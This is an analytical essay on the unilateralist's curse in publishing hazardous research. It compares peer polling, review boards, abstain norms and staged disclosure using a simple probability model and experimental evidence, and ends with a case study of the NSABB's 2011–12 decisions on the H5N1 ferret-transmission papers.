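# Which procedures reduce unilateralist errors when hazardous research is released

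## The unilateralist's curse and the four remedies

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act alone based on their own estimate of the benefit. It matters for research because several people usually have access to a new result, including the co-authors, a reviewer who has read the manuscript, and perhaps a rival laboratory that found the same thing a month later. Any of them can publish it, and publication can't be undone.

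*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the idea with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become common knowledge.

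Each scientist in this story is a potential releaser, meaning anyone who could make the result public without the others' consent. The result poses an information hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses that term for the risk that spreading true information will do harm or help somebody else to do it. The group can err by releasing something that should have been withheld (a false release) or by withholding something that should have been released (a false withholding), such as a finding that other laboratories needed to develop a treatment.

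Real cases are often harder to judge than the invented one. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland, and Bostrom and colleagues count this as a clear error. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the mechanism secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, pieced it together and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy did more damage than their article would. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure that this was a false release, and the question is still disputed.

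### Why the most optimistic judge decides

Economists know the same mechanism from auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Oil companies found it first, when they noticed that the plots they won in bidding for drilling rights held less oil than they had expected. Their geologists were not at fault, as the economist Richard Thaler recounts in Michigan Public's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025). Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate wins, and the highest of a dozen honest estimates is probably too high.

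The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) illustrates this with a raw diamond that several dealers could each resell for the same price. The dealer who wins learns that all the others thought the stone was worth less. A careful dealer allows for this by bidding below their own best estimate, and lower still when the value is very uncertain. Thaler adds that bidders should be more cautious when they have more rivals.

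Untrained people mostly fail to make that correction. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran sealed-bid auctions with 419 business students at Boston University. The students bid on lots of coins or paper clips without being told that each lot was worth $8.00. They guessed $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about two dollars on average. A few very high bids raised that figure, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the winning bid averaged less than $8.00. Bidding lower in larger groups would have protected the students, but they did not bid noticeably lower in a group of 26 than in a group of 4.

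In the unilateralist's curse, estimates of how much good a publication would do take the place of an auction's bids. The selection effect is the error that arises because the highest estimate in the group, not the typical one, decides the outcome. The curse does not depend on selfishness. Unlike bidders, who act for themselves, the potential releasers whom Bostrom and colleagues describe all want the common good and disagree only about what would serve it. Nor does the curse depend on individual bias. Even if every scientist is as likely to underrate the benefit of publishing as to overrate it, those who underrate it do nothing, while a single large overestimate is enough to get the paper published. Each additional potential releaser adds another chance of such an overestimate.

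Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, seems to conflict with the unilateralist's curse. It holds that if people are individually more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, their collective judgement improves as the group grows. Both results can be true of the same group. As the group grows, its average estimate gets better and its highest estimate gets worse, so the outcome depends heavily on which estimate the decision is based on.

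The curse can also run in reverse. When a group can act only if everyone agrees, its most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution that the rest support. Letting any single reviewer block a paper would therefore lead to fewer papers being wrongly released but more being wrongly withheld.

### When asking more people adds little

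The obvious response is to ask somebody else. How much that helps depends on whether the other person's mistakes differ from one's own.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges share because they have the same data, training or interests, so asking more of them adds little. For example, if someone planning a walk asks four friends whether it will rain, and all four have looked at the same forecast, their answers amount to one piece of evidence. The forecast may be too pessimistic on some days and too optimistic on others, but whenever it is wrong, all four friends will be wrong in the same way.

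Shared bias is a tendency of all the judges to err in the same direction, and averaging their estimates cannot remove it. The Boston students as a group undervalued the coins and paper clips by nearly three dollars, so averaging all their guesses gave a figure that was too low by that amount. Judges with separate sources of information help against correlated errors, but they help against a shared bias only if some of them come from outside the group that has it.

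Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, distinguish shared optimism from the curse itself, because an optimist would release too much even if nobody else could act. They also note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation without performing worse, though this doesn't show how much correlation exists in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that when critics challenged influenza researchers' riskier experiments, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. Approval from such reviewers is weak evidence that an outsider would approve.

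### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues' general answer is a principle of conformity. A person who acts for the common good and knows that others could also act alone should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the excess action the curse would otherwise produce. The same applies to blocking something alone. The principle doesn't specify how to make this adjustment, and they describe three models for doing it.

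In collective deliberation, the potential releasers share their data and reasoning to try to resolve their disagreement. This sometimes works, but they may be unable to identify one another, talking takes time, and people often still disagree about a project's value after being thoroughly briefed.

Potential releasers can also adjust their own estimates without talking to each other, which Bostrom and colleagues call the meta-rationality model. Each supposes that they are the most optimistic person in the group and that everyone else has decided against release, works out what that would imply about their own judgement, and goes ahead only if release still looks worthwhile. The diamond dealer lowers their bid for the same reason. This method typically requires some idea of how many other potential releasers exist, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do the reasoning properly,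 partly because the value of a publication seldom comes as a single number.

Moral deference means deferring in action while keeping one's own beliefs. The paper's slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought." A scientist may remain convinced that a result should be published but withhold it because the group decided against publication. Almost any way of choosing who decides will remove the selection effect, provided it does not favour optimists. The paper's deliberately silly example is to let the tallest person decide. More practically, scientists can follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote among those able to act and abide by the result. If no vote is possible, each person can act only when they believe a majority would have approved.

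One problem with voting is deciding who should vote. People who thought a line of research was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to pursue it, so a poll of those who can may favour its supporters. It is also unclear whether someone who intends to ignore the result should have a vote.

### The four remedies

Peer polling means asking others who have the result or could judge it whether to release it, and giving weight to their answers. It is a form of collective deliberation, though a scientist who only counts the answers and becomes more doubtful is adjusting their own estimate. The poll binds nobody, so the person who asked can still release the result, and so can anyone else who could release it but never took part.

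A review board is a standing or appointed body that advises or decides on release. It is a form of deference in action, at least when potential releasers treat its verdict as final. If they feel free to ignore its advice, it is closer to a formal kind of peer polling. The board's jurisdiction matters as much as its judgement. Bostrom and colleagues point out that where only national rules exist, the curse recurs between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

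A default-to-abstain norm is a shared rule that nobody proceeds until a stated condition is met. This too is deference in action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974. Such a norm can stop an optimist from moving first only if the optimist follows it.

Staged disclosure means releasing research in steps, by content, audience or date, with a chance to stop between steps. It belongs to none of the three models because it does not combine anyone's judgements. A lone optimist can run a staged release without consulting other people. But staging can make an error smaller or reveal it before the last step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach for open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Under its tiered system, the degree of openness depends on demonstrated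 safety and the risks of the setting.

Withholding part of a result also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They published their papers but, with the journal's agreement, withheld the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from people who might misuse it, but also from most of the laboratories that could have worked on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take the episode as a warning that too much caution can make it harder to find out how dangerous something is.

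### Why secrets make consultation harder

Thomas Austin could have consulted every farmer in Australia without releasing any rabbits, but a scientist who consults others about a dangerous result spreads it. In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues note that outsiders cannot judge whether a discovery should be released without knowing what it is, and that telling them may amount to releasing it. They suggest that the insiders imagine a world in which others knew the secret, and consider how a majority there would vote on releasing it in the actual world. But this leaves the decision to the insiders, with whatever errors they share. Real consultation has a different drawback, because everyone who learns the details could also release them.

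The other difficulty is that publication is permanent, whereas a withheld result can still be published later. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but a weaker one if others are likely to rediscover the result independently. In 2001 Australian researchers published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and readers immediately worried about smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Scientists at the researchers' institution thought the result was predictable. If they were right, withholding the paper would not have kept others from the result for long, although other critics held that the paper offered nothing but danger.

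Waiting too long to decide is also risky. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to publish a paper draws attention to its contents and shows malicious readers which methods experts fear.

### Does the curse need lifting?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that, judged against history, their principle might have done more harm than good, because mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. One of their replies is that people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Another is that scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have offset an opposite fault.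 Bostrom and colleagues accept in the working paper that lifting the curse alone could therefore make matters worse wherever excessive deference persists.

Armstrong accepts the theory but questions how often it matters. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong therefore sees the curse as a serious concern mainly for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such later checks. Hazardous research often fits all three categories, and once a dangerous method is published, there may be no later chance to stop it.

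How well a remedy works in a particular case comes down to five questions.

1. Who could have released the result? The answer includes rivals close to the same discovery as well as the people who made it.
2. Whom did they ask, and how much did those people get to see?
3. How independent were the judges' errors? Five reviewers from one field may amount to little more than one.
4. Did a refusal hold? A "no" from one journal or government achieves little if another says "yes".
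5. What did people learn afterwards? Later events can show that a fear was exaggerated or that a secret was about to come out anyway, though a release that has done no visible harm so far may still have been a bad bet.

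## What a simple model predicts for each remedy

Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse with a mathematical model that also allows a rough comparison of the remedies. Suppose publishing a result has a true value V, the net good it would do. If V is negative, the result should stay secret. Each of N potential releasers estimates V, and each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors average zero, so nobody is biased for or against publishing. Anyone whose estimate is above zero publishes.

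Let p be the chance that one particular person publishes when V is negative. This happens when the person's error is larger than −V, so p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If the errors are independent, all N people correctly hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of a false release is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If V = −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single judge publishes 16% of the time. When two people can each publish, the chance that at least one does is 29%. The chance rises to about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though each is as careful as the single judge.

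The chance of a false release also depends on how large the harm is relative to the errors in people's estimates. With five potential releasers, a slightly harmful result (V = −0.25) is released 92% of the time and a very harmful one (V = −2) only 11% of the time, because nearly everyone recognises that the second is harmful. But if the harm is ten times as large and the estimates are ten times as uncertain, the chance is unchanged.

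### Five rules compared

The remedies change how the five estimates turn into a decision. The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong outcome. Most columns are for a result that should be withheld (V = −1), and the last is for one that should be released (V = +1).

| Who decides | V = −1, independent errors | V = −1, correlation 0.5 | V = −1, correlation 1 | V = −1, shared bias of +1 | V = +1, independent errors |
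|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One designated judge | 16% | 16% | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | 41% | 16% | 97% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% | 50% | 3% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% | 50% | 1% |
| All five must consent | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16% | 3% | 58% |

When errors are independent, the majority vote does well because three of the five people have to make the same mistake. Averaging does slightly better because it also uses the size of each estimate. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.45 and so rarely exceeds 1. Even appointing one judge at random removes most of the problem.

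The figure for averaging is the best case for peer polling, in which all five potential releasers exchange honest estimates and act on the average. If only one of them takes a poll and the other four still act on their own judgement, the chance of a false release falls only from 58% to 50%. Polling therefore works much better when all of them do it.

A review board with binding authority corresponds to the designated judge if one official decides, and to the majority vote if several members decide. The error rate stays low only if there is one board, because the second row of the table applies again when a researcher can take a rejected paper to another board.

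The effect of a default-to-abstain norm depends on who breaks it. If one of the five, chosen at random, ignores the norm, the chance of a false release is 16%, and if two do, it is 29%. People seldom break a norm at random, however, and if everyone with a favourable estimate breaks it, the chance is 58%, the same as with no norm. If the norm is lifted by a majority vote, it has the error rates of a majority vote, and if it is never lifted, it withholds every good result along with the bad ones.

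Differences in what people want can have the same effect as errors. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) model firms whose members have different preferences. If two members would each independently approve a project half the time, a firm that requires both to agree approves a quarter of projects, and one that requires only one approval accepts three quarters. They find that requiring unanimity makes a firm behave roughly like its most reluctant member on each question, and so more averse to risk, while letting any single member approve makes it seek risk. Better information would not remove this effect, because it does not come from mistakes.

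### What correlation and shared bias do

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are independent. We can extend their model to correlated errors by splitting each person's error into a part common to everyone and a private part. A correlation of 0.5 between two people's errors means that the common part accounts for half the variance in each.

At that level, the chance that at least one of the five publishes a harmful result falls from 58% to 41%, because their estimates are more alike and the most optimistic one stands out less. But averaging also helps less, and its error rate rises from 1% to 10%. At a correlation of 1, all five have the same estimate and every rule has an error rate of 16%.

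Adding more judges does little to restore the benefit. The variance of the average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, where N is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, so it never falls below ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, thousands of judges averaging their estimates would still approve the harmful result about 8% of the time, and averaging five such judges reduces error less than averaging two independent ones.

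Shared bias is worse. Suppose that all five judges overrate the benefit of publishing by 1, perhaps because they all work in the field and want it to advance. Their estimates of a harmful result then centre on zero. A majority vote or an average gets the answer wrong half the time, and a larger panel from the same field would do no better. Replacing two of the five with outsiders without the bias would cut the error rate of the average from 50% to 19%. Requiring all five to consent also helps, because even biased judges rarely all favour publishing the same harmful result.

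A unanimous vote can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts whose judges may have been captured by an outside interest. An honest panel and a captured one look most alike when every judge votes the same way. The best rule in that setting acquits when all the judges vote to convict, but can convict when some dissent. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin of ancient Judaea. A unanimous vote to publish hazardous research would raise a similar worry if the panel's members shared a funder or a research programme.

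### The price of caution

If all five must consent, a harmful result is almost never released, but a good one is often blocked. When V = +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five underestimates the benefit badly enough to object. This is the same as the chance that a result with V = −1 is published when anyone can release it. The value of a veto therefore depends on how the harm from releasing a bad result compares with the loss from withholding a useful one. If the two are equally large and equally likely, a veto is as bad as letting anyone publish, and a majority vote is far better than either.

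This calculation assumes that people vote for what they privately believe, but voting theorists doubt that sensible people always would. If a court convicts only by unanimous vote, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can affect the verdict only when every other juror votes guilty. In that case, the others probably have evidence that the juror lacks, so perhaps the juror should vote guilty too. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that if every juror reasons this way, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than a majority rule.

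*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found the opposite in the laboratory, where juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model, and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity beats every other voting rule. So the table's prediction that a veto reduces false releases probably holds for real panels, at least where members can talk before they vote.

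### Discounting one's own estimate

When consultation is impossible, a potential releaser can only become more cautious alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each should be. They assume that the values of possible publications are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that everyone knows this and uses the same threshold. A sole potential releaser should publish a result whenever their estimate of its value is above 0. With two potential releasers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

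The same calculation for five people gives a threshold of about 1.13. If all five use it, the chance that a result with V = −1 is released falls from 58% to 8%, and a good result (V = +1) stays secret only about 5% of the time. This threshold doesn't work as well as voting, but nobody has to reveal the secret or even know who the others are.

The method also requires a reasonably accurate estimate of how independent the errors are. If the five make identical errors, there is no selection effect to correct, and a threshold set for independent errors makes them withhold a good result 55% of the time. The threshold also does not remove shared bias. With a bias of +1, the five still publish the harmful result half the time.

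Some game theorists argue that fully rational people would avoid the unilateralist's curse entirely. Their argument applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury reasoning to a dangerous paper. Suppose that 15 people could each write it, that half of such papers are beneficial, and that each person judges correctly 75% of the time. One of them thinks the paper would do good. This person's decision matters only if the other 14 all stay silent, because otherwise someone else will write the paper anyway. If they are silent because they judged the paper harmful, the odds that it is harmful are about 1.6 million to one, so it is sensible to stay silent too.

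But the other 14 can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, nobody learns anything from silence, and each person should go back to trusting their own judgement and write the paper. The reasoning reaches a stable answer only if people with a favourable view choose at random whether to write the paper. In this example, each of them should write it about 15% of the time, which is just often enough for the others' silence to make publishing and staying silent equally attractive.

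If all 15 people acted on their own judgement, a harmful paper would appear 99% of the time. With the randomised strategy, it would appear about 43% of the time, and a beneficial paper would go unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time. A large group whose members cannot consult therefore need not release harmful results almost every time, but it makes many more errors than a group that can vote.

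### Do people discount in practice?

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, tested the crucial step of working out what follows if one's own choice is decisive. One ball was drawn at random from a jar of ten, some red and some blue. A participant and two computers then voted on its colour, and the participant earned $2 if the majority was right.

The participants did not see the ball, but they knew how many balls of each colour the jar held and the computers' voting rules. Both computers saw the ball and always voted red if it was red, but if it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability and red otherwise. The participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue. So voting blue was the best choice even if nine of the ten balls were red.

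Most participants missed this. Without feedback, 79% were still not voting this way after several rounds, and with detailed feedback after each round, 50% were not. Esponda and Vespa then let new participants see the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed to draw the right conclusion from a split. Of those who succeeded, 79% failed when they tried the original version.

People can evidently learn from disagreement they see, but they struggle when they have to imagine it. This favours peer polling over private discounting. A scientist is more likely to take colleagues' views into account after receiving three refusals from them than after trying to work out what they would think.

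Jury experiments suggest that people are better at this. Participants often vote against their own evidence when a verdict has to be unanimous, as the theory recommends. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that they generally do so less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found the same strategic voting without telling participants how reliable the evidence was, which is closer to real life. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, also found behaviour consistent with strategic voting in several variations of the jury game, though largely not in another.

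However, a juror who votes against their own evidence has not necessarily reasoned correctly. Esponda and Vespa point out that some jurors may vote to convict only because they do not want to be the one person who lets the defendant go free. Their own experiment rules out such explanations better because participants know how the other voters behave and need to do almost no arithmetic, so it is the better guide to whether a scientist would discount correctly.

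Evidence from auctions is also discouraging. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) summarises four decades of experiments in which the winner's curse persisted despite high stakes, public information and moderate experience. It faded only among bidders with extensive practice. Construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better in the laboratory than students, perhaps because the rules of thumb they used at work did not carry over. Few scientists will decide whether to release a dangerous result more than once or twice in a career, so most will not get that much practice.

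### Do groups do better?

In *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015) studied how groups can correct or spread their members' mistakes, using a game in which participants bid for a company. The company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller, played by a computer, knew its value. The computer accepted any bid at or above the company's value to the seller, so a successful bid was a sign that the company was worth less than the buyer might have hoped, and buyers who overlooked this overpaid.

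The company had five possible values in the easy version and a hundred in the difficult one. Everyone first played alone for six rounds. Some then continued alone for another twenty, while others joined groups of three. Each group member proposed a bid, then the three chatted online for up to two minutes and had to agree on one bid.

In the easy version, the groups' share of optimal bids rose from 31% when the members played alone to 52% in the last eight rounds, and their share of bids that would lose money on average fell from 18% to 11%. People who continued alone hardly changed. In the difficult version, joining a group initially lowered the share of near-optimal bids from 22% to 7%. It recovered to 18% by the end, which was still no better than the same people had managed alone. Only ten groups played the difficult version, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the contrast between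 the two versions.

The reason for the difference is visible in the chat logs and proposals. If one member who understood the problem could always persuade the other two, groups in the difficult version would have bid near-optimally about 53% of the time, but they did so 13% of the time. When members disagreed, the group usually chose the middle proposal.

Choosing the middle proposal is much like taking a majority vote. It protects the group against one eccentric member, which is the protection needed against the unilateralist's curse. But if most members misunderstand the danger in the same way, the one who understands it will probably lose the argument. Discussion among potential releasers is therefore most useful when the hazard is easy to explain. For a subtle hazard, it may matter more that someone on the panel has relevant expertise and the others have reason to defer to it.

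### When releasing in stages helps

Staged disclosure does nothing about the selection effect at the first step, so its benefit has to come from what happens afterwards.

Suppose the five potential releasers face the same harmful result, but whoever releases it must do so in two steps. The first step does one fifth of the harm and produces one new piece of public evidence about V, as reliable as one person's estimate. Everyone agrees to stop unless that evidence is favourable. If a full release does a harm of 1, releasing everything at once causes an expected harm of 0.58, because somebody releases it 58% of the time. With two steps, somebody still begins 58% of the time, but the evidence is wrongly favourable in only 16% of those cases, so the expected harm falls to 0.19.

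Most of that gain depends on three conditions.

- There must be a real chance to stop, and stopping must bind everyone. If each of the five reads the evidence separately and can release the rest, the selection effect returns at the second step and the expected harm is 0.38.
- The first step must teach people something. If it produces no evidence before the second step is due, the releaser carries on with the original mistaken estimate and the expected harm is still 0.58. Waiting six months helps only if someone uses the time to find out more.
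- Outsiders must be unable to reconstruct the remainder. If the first step tells a competent reader how to work out the rest, stopping is no longer possible in practice. An announcement that a method works may be enough, because it tells others that the search is worth the effort.

When the result is good, staging also loses about 13% of the total benefit on average, because the evidence wrongly stops the release 16% of the time. People may also begin too readily if they expect a second decision. If the five become willing to take the first step with estimates as low as −0.5, somebody begins 84% of the time and the expected harm rises from 0.19 to 0.28. That is still less than half the harm of releasing everything at once, so under these assumptions staging is worthwhile even if it makes people somewhat bolder.

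### Is the curse mostly good?

All these comparisons treat unilateral action as a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this with further historical examples, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It also notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded in a 2013 working paper that Galileo might have had to obey the Church under their principle, a passage missing from the published version. The essay mainly argues that a general principle of conformity would add to the strong pressures to conform that people already face, including loyalty to friends, lost promotions, lawsuits and sometimes prison.

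Suppose five officials could each leak a document that ought to be public (V = +1), but all of them underrate the benefit by 1 because they share an institution's loyalties. In the model, a majority would vote against the leak half the time, but if any one of them can act alone, the document stays secret only 3% of the time. Unilateral action is therefore a valuable safeguard when a group shares a bias towards secrecy, as Ellsberg's colleagues may have done.

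Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could also include people who are unable to act. Many outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. In the model, this adds judges without the shared bias. The reply is sound for a leaked policy document, because Ellsberg could have described its general nature to outsiders, but it is much harder to apply to a method for making something dangerous.

Many of the historical examples also compare unilateral action with the wrong alternative. The Church and the medical establishment could often block a new idea outright, which is closer to a veto than to a fair vote. If good initiatives help as much as bad ones harm, letting anyone act beats a veto whenever more than half of initiatives are good, but it beats a majority vote of independent judges only when fewer than about one in nineteen is harmful. A long list of successful mavericks does not show that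 harmful initiatives were that rare. One reader also replied to the essay that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good, which was hardly true of Galileo and the Church.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a more instructive case because the motives were good on all sides. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his decision to speak was a mistake, but his reassessment shows that a thoughtful person can misjudge the risks on which such a decision depends.

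Armstrong offers a different reason not to worry too much, which is that societies often work well even though individuals judge badly. Most new businesses may be a mistake for their founders, for example, but an economy benefits when many people try. The comparison has limits, because a founder who misjudges the market mostly loses their own and their investors' money, whereas a dangerous publication does much of its harm to the public. Armstrong exempts rare disasters from this argument. People have little data on them and rely on models, so their conclusions vary widely and the curse gets stronger. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 2 while V stays at −1, the chance that one of the five publishes rises from 58% to 84%.

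The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but maintains that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. The dispute over the mousepox paper suggests otherwise, since informed people with no wish to cause harm disagreed about whether publishing it added any danger. Scientists are also under pressure to publish because, as Bostrom and colleagues observe, modern science honours originality and being first. Researchers with a striking result are therefore more likely to share a bias towards publishing than towards secrecy, so the safeguard that served Ellsberg's readers works against everyone else.

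The objection is persuasive as a warning against applying the principle of conformity everywhere, particularly to opinions. Another reader's reply points out that pressure to agree destroys the independent thinking that makes a poll useful. In the model, people who adjust their estimates to match their colleagues' before voting raise the correlation, and at a correlation of 1 a vote of five is no better than one person's guess. Potential releasers should therefore write down their own judgements before hearing anyone else's, and defer to others only when deciding whether to release.

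## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: a national review board

In the autumn of 2011, a US government advisory board had to judge whether two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish in full. It first recommended withholding the details, but four months later recommended publishing both papers. Conditions for a review board were fairly good because there was a single national board, the researchers cooperated, and both journals were willing to wait.

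The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) grew out of the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. Congress then asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to handle research that could help attackers as well as defenders. An Academies panel listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a pathogen more virulent, and called for a national advisory board. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, managed the NSABB, whose first members took office in 2005. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first ran in *Nature*, their backgrounds ranged from biology and medicine to national security and law.

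### A unanimous call to withhold the details

H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily from person to person. In 2006 an NIH panel made it a priority to learn whether the virus could evolve to do so. NIH then funded two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Both teams produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

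Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. On 12 October, eight members of the board received copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of its 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

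On 21 November, the board recommended publishing the conclusions but giving the methods and data needed to repeat the experiments only to approved scientists and health officials, a form of staged disclosure. It had never before recommended restricting a paper. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints a commentary in which board members said that they had been unanimous and had found the potential harm unusually large. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had disliked the idea of censoring papers until he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

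The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, accepted the board's advice in December and passed it to the authors and journals as a non-binding recommendation. Both journals still held the papers back until the board changed its advice. In January, flu researchers also announced a voluntary pause in some H5N1 experiments.

### Nobody could run the restricted channel

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. The group included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and shortened versions under tight security.

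The participants saw no practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, deliver the information securely to many countries and keep it confidential under differing national laws. Some also warned that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, because the methods were already in wide use. The group preferred full publication, but only after a public explanation of the research and a review of laboratory safety.

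Casadevall thought the instructions should not be published because the work was easy to repeat, while people in Geneva thought that, for the same reason, withholding them would achieve little. Whether withholding them would help depends on who might misuse the papers. Experts could fill in the gaps, but Lewis and colleagues point out that publicising even easily rediscovered information can be risky when many unsophisticated people might misuse it, because many of them could not find it themselves.

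On the other hand, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue that such people would struggle even with a complete paper, because much laboratory skill comes only from practice alongside experienced colleagues. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried and failed to develop biological weapons. If they are right, the withheld details would have mattered most to people skilled enough to use them but not to reconstruct them. The board needed to know how many people fit that description, and this was one of the points in dispute after its second vote.

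### Why the board reversed itself

MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* reports that Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both teams, asked the board to reconsider in light of what the researchers had told the Geneva meeting. The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence, then heard from the authors and other experts and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

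The official explanation for the change was better information. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The researchers had explained in Geneva that the viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials watch for worrying changes in wild viruses, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation.

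The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's viruses did appear to combine both properties. They also doubted that the findings would help existing surveillance much. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, saw no new data that made the viruses look less dangerous. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about the uncertainty. Kawaoka's paper caused less disagreement because his team had worked with a less virulent strain.

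New information therefore explains the vote on Kawaoka's paper better than the vote on Fouchier's. The available choices had also changed for both papers. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws in other countries made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. In November the members could choose a middle course, but in March they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member whose view of the danger had not changed could reasonably have voted for restriction in November and publication in March. Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

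The voting rule mattered more than absences. Eighteen of the 22 voting members took part in March, and 12 of them supported publishing Fouchier's paper. That is two thirds, so a board that required three quarters to approve publication would have withheld it. Absences do not explain the reversal, because the paper would still have passed by 12 to 10 if the other four members had all opposed it.

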